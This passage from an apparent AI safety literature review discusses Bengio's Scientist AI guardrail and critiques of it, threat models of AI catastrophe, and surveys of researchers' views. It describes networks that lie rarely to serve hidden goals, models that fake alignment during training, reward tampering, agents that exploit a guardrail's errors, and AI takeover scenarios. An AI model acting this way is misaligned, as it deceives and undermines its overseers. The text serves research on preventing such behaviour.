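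Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, which is an advantage over many proposals for provably safe AI. Those proposals need a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio thinks is essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society. If a description is ambiguous, the Predictor should give weight to several readings of it, and the guardrail should become more cautious.

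### Goals that arise inside the predictor

A network could develop goals even if training doesn't reward it for the consequences of its outputs. Carlsmith thought that planning could arise inside a model trained only to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Such a network could answer accurately nearly all the time and lie only when lying would serve that objective.

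Bengio and colleagues reply that lying moves the network away from the posterior, which raises its loss. But the increase might be very small. If 1% of training questions concern harm, and the network lies on one in 10,000 of those, it lies on one question in a million. They require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but a network that lies this rarely would still have almost the same loss as an honest one. The argument then depends on the claim that such networks are rare within their band of loss.

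As a second check, the Explainer has to state the reasons for a prediction as sentences, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one. Training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. A hidden plan that affected an answer should appear among the reasons if the system could express it in words.

Some of what a network has inferred may not be expressible in this way. The general problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred, instead of what a person would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. A network could still contain a process that writes coherent explanations and steers a few important answers.

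*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 plan, also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The June 2026 version of the plan partly answers this by including the system's own published forecasts among the things the system predicts. But a predictor that can reason about the effects of its answers has some of the knowledge it would need to scheme, so its safety depends on having no motive to use that knowledge.

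### Experiments and scale

Nobody has reported results from a Scientist AI trained the way the theorem requires, so the evidence for the design is so far theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Predictor.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could either train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, or continue training an existing model on the rewritten data. He hopes these experiments will show that deception decreases while ability stays the same. The second option is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, because an existing model has already learned to imitate people. It could still produce a useful guardrail, which is LawZero's first aim.

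At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

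### Whether it could compete

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size, since it can use the same kinds of network and raw text. Using it to monitor another company's agent would roughly double the total computation if it had to match the agent's ability. He thinks a guardrail could use less computation because it specialises in predicting harm. A full replacement for today's agents would need the resources of a leading AI company, which LawZero doesn't have. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics expect the method to be less sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

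*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* agrees with Gwern that an AI that cannot act will fall behind one that can, and adds that observation alone may not reveal what causes what. For example, if people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Giving the drug to randomly chosen patients would settle the question.

A commenter answered that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, so text contains a lot of causal information. The critic replied that a system relying on this would organise what people already know, not do science. But the training data would also include the results of people's experiments. The predictor cannot choose the next experiment, an ability that mattered in the search for a software bug.

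Bengio replies that a good predictor can recommend experiments without running them. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would succeed 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, while another would succeed 60% and 40%. On average, the first experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, and the second about 0.03. Software can make this comparison using only the Predictor's probabilities, then recommend the better experiment to a scientist. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the system has no drive to resolve its uncertainty. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions.

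This answers the claim that a predictor could contribute nothing to new science, but it keeps a person in the loop, with the drawbacks that Gwern described. A predictor may also lack practical skill. Wiblin pointed out that knowledgeable models struggled with simple web pages until developers trained them to act. Bengio would train the Predictor on records of what agents did and what happened next. Such records might be enough for common tasks, but RL has given models much of their reliability, and nobody has shown that prediction from records can replace it.

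Bengio thinks the design might do better than current models, because it has to break its reasoning into statements that it can check separately. In ordinary models, a persuasive but faulty chain of reasoning can earn a high score. His hope is reasonable for fields such as mathematics and medicine, but it too is untested.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. A short program could list 50 possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, add the result to its next query and repeat. The system would plan agentically in Carlsmith's sense, even if the Predictor had no preference about any of the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* already warned that users might do this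 deliberately or by accident.

The critic of the 2025 plan shares Armstrong's worry that such a system might recommend building an agent, for example to cure cancer. The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, but an honest one might rate the statement "An autonomous AI would find a cure within ten years" as likely. The guardrail would then have to assess whether telling the user this would lead to harm.

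Bengio now intends to build an agent himself, because he accepts that customers want agents. It would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The danger is that a search through many actions will find the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly rates one action in 10,000 as both safe and unusually effective, a program that compares 100,000 actions will find about ten such actions, and it will tend to choose one of them because they look better than the rest.

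Bengio proposes two defences. The system would estimate its own error and reject actions whose risk it cannot judge reliably. Developers would also train the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, so that this part does not learn to exploit the guardrail's weak points. He says similar mathematics gives this agent the same kind of guarantee, but the June 2026 theorem does not cover it, and LawZero describes agentic versions as current research. If a user gave such an agent a long-term goal, it could have the usual reasons to seek power, and its safety would depend on accurate estimates of harm.

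Other people might build the agent without those defences. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask the system only factual questions, not questions about what an agent would do. That would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist would make a drug, but it would not restrain whoever controls the system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI. He also pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, so he wants international agreements on who controls advanced AI.

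## Whether the literature gives non-agentic AI enough attention

Some critics of the literature on AI catastrophe say it neglects dangers that don't involve a misaligned agent, such as an engineered pandemic. Others say it neglects safer designs without agency, such as Drexler's AI services and Bengio's Scientist AI. The two complaints rest on different evidence, so a reader could accept one and reject the other.

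### Counting the assumption

*Threat Model Literature Review*, the 2022 survey by DeepMind researchers, covers ten threat models. Paul Christiano proposed two of them. Carlsmith, Ngo, Shah and Soares proposed one each, as did Ajeya Cotra, Evan Hubinger, Andrew Critch, and Michael Cohen and colleagues.

| Threat model | What goes wrong | Needs an AI that seeks power for its own goals? |
|---|---|---|
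| Carlsmith | Planning systems with faulty objectives seek power | Yes |
| Christiano, part 2 | Training favours systems that want influence, because they behave well while they are weak | Yes |
| Cotra | A model learns to look good to its human evaluators, and takes over once it can | Yes |
| Ngo | A model's goals extend beyond what people can supervise | Yes |
| Shah | Training finds a program that chooses plans by their consequences | Yes |
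| Soares | A model's abilities carry over to new situations, but its good behaviour does not | Yes |
| Hubinger | A model pretends during training to share its developers' goals | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | An agent interferes with the source of its reward | Yes |
| Critch | Competing automated companies use up what people need to live | No |
| Christiano, part 1 | AI achieves what people can measure instead of what they want | No |

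Eight of the ten scenarios need a misaligned agent, and the number may be nine, because Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined power-seeking in part 1 of his story too. The DeepMind researchers analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because many people understand the story that way.

They also found that some of these threat models do little to justify the assumption. Cohen and colleagues start from an agent that makes long-term plans to achieve a goal, an assumption the reviewers call non-obvious. In Hubinger's account, training turns a model's initial goals into long-term ones, but the reviewers found it unclear how or why this would happen.

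The review only covers catastrophes from misaligned AI, however, so it leaves out misuse. Broader lists of risks suggest a very different balance. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach and name four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user tells an AI to cause harm that its developer does not want.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer does not want.
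- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Among AI risks, only misalignment requires an AI that works against its developer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Of these, only sudden loss of control clearly requires a misaligned agent.

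But the number of categories is a poor measure of attention, because researchers may spend most of their time on one of them. Shah and colleagues name four areas but concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer would struggle to provide.

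This is a reasonable division of labour for a developer, as long as somebody else works on the structural risks. Chin reports that AI companies typically base their tests of dangerous capabilities on weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. These tests cover misuse and misaligned agents fairly well, but they would not detect the dangers Critch describes.

### Getting what you measure

In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a failure that arises because AI is much better at achieving goals people can easily measure than goals they can't. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotypical AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

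Suppose a city uses AI to reduce burglary and scores it on the number of reported burglaries, which is 1,000 a year. Better street lighting would prevent 100 burglaries. Making the reporting system slow and confusing would lead 500 victims to give up on reporting. The second change would improve the AI's score five times as much as the first, although the city would have as many burglaries as before.

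At first people would notice and choose a better measure, such as a survey of residents. Christiano worries that as AI improves, people's ability to choose good measures will fall further behind, until human values no longer shape where society is going.

This scenario requires a system that searches hard for ways to raise a score, but the system need not act by itself. A tool that only recommends policies would give the city the same bad advice if its developers scored it the same way. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay that questions whether the danger is likely enough to worry about, describes the scenario as a story about special-purpose AI.

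The most important objection, raised by the DeepMind researchers, is that people may be able to keep correcting their measures if nothing is working against them, especially with help from AI. The result might also be no worse than a familiar society in which shareholders or corrupt officials have too much influence.

### Competition between obedient systems

In Critch's story, companies automate management because those that refuse lose business. Then they automate engineering and other jobs, and trade more and more with one another. People get very cheap goods but can no longer tell whether the companies are serving them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

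Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning its outcome hardly depends on which agents take part or how they work. It doesn't matter which jobs companies automate first, and if one company held back, another would take its place.

This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose ten companies each earn $10 million a year from a process that pollutes a river, and each company's pollution costs every one of the ten owners $2 million. An owner who stops loses $10 million and saves only $2 million, so nobody stops. Each owner then earns $10 million but loses $20 million to pollution.

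The AI systems in this story do have to act, since they run the companies, but none of them has to deceive anyone or disobey. Some readers replied that such failures would not threaten humanity's survival if each AI were aligned with its owner. Presumably the ten owners would tell their systems to negotiate a limit on pollution. Critch thinks solving alignment and getting people to cooperate both matter. Obedient AI may not be enough, since countries have struggled to agree on limits for fossil fuels even though their leaders understand the problem.

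### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, so they cannot neglect people completely.

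AI that replaced human workers would weaken both kinds of influence. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, wages would provide about 60% of its revenue. If AI reduced labour's share to 5%, the government could neglect workers while putting only 5% of its revenue at risk. Consumers without wages would also have less influence over what companies produce.

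Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. For example, voters might try to protect jobs through regulation, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. For a time, people might live well on investments or government payments while losing their say in how the economy develops. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food.

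The authors conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent this. The scenario needs AI that can replace workers, which probably means agents in the everyday sense, but those agents can be completely obedient. Tools that needed a person to carry out each step would keep people's work necessary, at the economic cost that Gwern describes. Drexler's services would not offer the same protection, because they could replace workers too.

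Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats society as too passive because it includes many feedback loops that worsen the danger but none that slow it down, such as protest or political conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and explain why resistance might fail. But Jedlička is right that failure is not the only plausible outcome. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social upheaval before it arrives.

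### Accumulating damage and misuse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. According to Jedlička's summary, these harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations.

For example, a country could probably recover from a cyberattack on its power grid, but it might not if the attack came after fake videos had destroyed trust in emergency broadcasts and mass unemployment had emptied the treasury. Careless or malicious people could cause each of these problems with ordinary software. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore doesn't require an AI with its own goals, although agents could make several of the harms worse. The likelihood of the final collapse is hard to estimate because it depends on how well societies recover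 between shocks.

Misuse scenarios depend least on the model being agentic, because a person supplies the goal. Chin describes one in which a malicious user releases a biological weapon with help from a model that knows a lot about biology. A chatbot that only answers questions could be enough for this. An agent might help more with a cyberattack, which can take thousands of steps.

| Route to catastrophe | Does the AI have to act by itself? | Does it have to scheme against people? |
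|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Yes | Usually |
| Getting what you measure | No | No |
| Competition between obedient systems | Yes, enough to run companies | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, enough to replace workers | No |
| Accumulating damage | No | No |
| Misuse | No, though acting can help | No |

Replacing agents with tools would therefore reduce only some of these dangers. It would do little to prevent misuse, because a tool that answers every question accurately would help a poisoner as well as a doctor. This is partly why the Scientist AI needs a guardrail.

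### What researchers think

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

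| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

In this sample, safety researchers and academics differed by only about 0.4 points on whether AI will develop self-preservation drives, but by more than 1.6 points on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

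The differences between professions are very uncertain, though. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Each of the safety researchers' nine published averages matches a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only about seven of them answered these questions. If one of them had changed an answer by one point, the average would have moved by 0.14.

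The question about tools also combines several ideas. Someone who expects AI to carry out long tasks for its users, but never to have goals of its own, could agree with the statement. The 37% who agreed may therefore include people who expect highly capable agents.

Field found that 29% of people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read that research. Respondents also changed their views little after reading a short passage about AI risk, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

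McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of the story in which misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Two interviewees, possibly including some of those already counted, said that only sufficiently agentic systems were worth worrying about. Several emphasised other dangers, such as extreme inequality or a breakdown of trust in institutions. McLean didn't interview anyone from MIRI, where support for the takeover story is strong, because nobody there was available.

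The largest survey covers AI researchers in general. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
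| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The most common worries do not involve AI with goals of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology whose risks come mainly from how people use it.

However, people can name something as their greatest worry without thinking it is the most dangerous possibility. Somebody who sees a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity might still answer "misinformation" because it is already happening. Field reports that roughly 40% of researchers in an earlier AI Impacts survey gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance, which is compatible with only 3.4% naming existential risk as their main worry.

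In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the survey answers by hand, which took some subjective judgement. Few respondents who worried about misuse explained what kind they meant. The survey was available only in English and had a 7.6% response rate. The answers also predate personal agents such as Dots and Muse, which may have changed some researchers' views.

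### Whether the risks get the right attention

It is fairer to compare the work of specialists in misaligned AI with their own beliefs than with the worries of all AI researchers, because these specialists naturally write mostly about misaligned AI.

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance considered how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about if one happened. On average, they gave a probability of 15% to 18% to each of five scenarios: a single hostile superintelligence, a group of influence-seeking AIs, the pursuit of easily measured goals, war, and misuse. They gave the remaining quarter to everything else.

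The superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios both need misaligned agents. Together they received about a third of the total, and about two-thirds of what the three misalignment scenarios received. Eight of the ten threat models that DeepMind's researchers reviewed need a misaligned agent. By this rough measure, the literature on misalignment gives agents only somewhat more attention than its own researchers' views would justify.

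The imbalance looks larger when war and misuse are included. The survey's organisers noted that researchers had examined the superintelligence scenario far more closely than the others, although respondents rated it about equally likely. These estimates are uncertain, since answers varied widely and the typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

A reader of DeepMind's review objected that a story about a scheming, power-seeking AI needs more assumptions than one about getting what you measure. Training on human approval already rewards a model for deceiving people, even if the model has no long-term plan. If the simpler story also ends in disaster, it should be more probable.

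One of the review's authors replied that the simplest story is "doom happens", which helps nobody to prevent it. In his view, a useful detail in a story should cover much of the danger and suggest something to work on. He guessed that misalignment catastrophes would involve explicit deception by AI 20 times as often as not. Deception also suggests a line of research, because an AI that knows it is deceiving people has information that researchers might learn to extract.

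The 20-to-1 figure is only one person's guess, but the reasoning is sound. Agents that work against correction deserve more study than their probability alone would suggest, because ordinary trial and error may not stop them. The same reasoning strengthens the case for designs without agency. If deceptive agents cause 95% of the danger from misalignment, a useful AI with no reason to deceive anyone would remove most of that danger.

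### Discussing alternatives and testing them

Drexler wrote his 2019 report partly because he saw a growing gap between theories that equated advanced AI with powerful agents and the services that companies were building. Bengio mainly criticizes companies, which he thinks are putting too much effort into general agents and too little into safer alternatives.

AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* is weak evidence that the field neglects non-agentic AI. It lists two reasons to expect goal-directed AI, one about training and one about coherence, and no reasons to doubt it. But the page was still a stub when its editors last changed it in September 2024, and Grace, who edited it, has examined the coherence argument in detail elsewhere.

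Researchers have debated alternatives to agentic AI since at least 2012, when Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tool AI. Gwern replied to Karnofsky in 2016, and Drexler's proposal drew detailed responses from Ngo and Shah. Convergence Analysis has treated agency as a variable in its scenario planning. In its review, the group separates the question of whether advanced AI will be agentic from the question of whether agentic AI will seek power, and suggests different strategies for different combinations of answers. For example, if advanced AI turned out not to be agentic by default, it might make sense to concentrate on other threats.

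There are also good reasons to study agents more than the alternatives. Companies are building agents, so research on them can prevent harm now. Two of the experts McLean interviewed favoured studying current language models even if human-level AI eventually takes another form, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They therefore prefer methods that developers can quickly add to existing training, and doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

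These reasons justify giving agents most of the attention, but not leaving the alternatives almost untested. Armstrong and O'Rorke tried their counterfactual oracle on a toy problem, and nobody has reported results from a Scientist AI trained as its designers intend. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues trained 144 copies of o3 to measure how much the grader's preferences about code influenced four versions of the model.

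Part of this difference comes from the designs themselves. Researchers can test an agent that a company has already trained, but they have to build a new design before they can test it. Some alternatives may also have attracted little investment because they looked unpromising. Drexler conceded in 2023 that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

But researchers could run useful tests without first building a full-sized competitor to today's models. They could take a small pretrained model and give two copies equal amounts of further training. One copy would learn to act through RL. The other would learn to predict the results of actions, and ordinary software would use those predictions to choose an action. Comparing the copies on the same tasks would show how much ability, if any, a developer gives up by avoiding RL.

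Drexler's safeguards could be tested in a similar way. Researchers could train all the agents in one group identically, and give the agents in a second group different training from each other and opposing roles. They could then give both groups an opportunity to cheat like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If the mixed group cheated just as often, one of Drexler's main arguments for services would be much weaker. If it cheated far less, developers would have a practical reason to build teams of agents that way.
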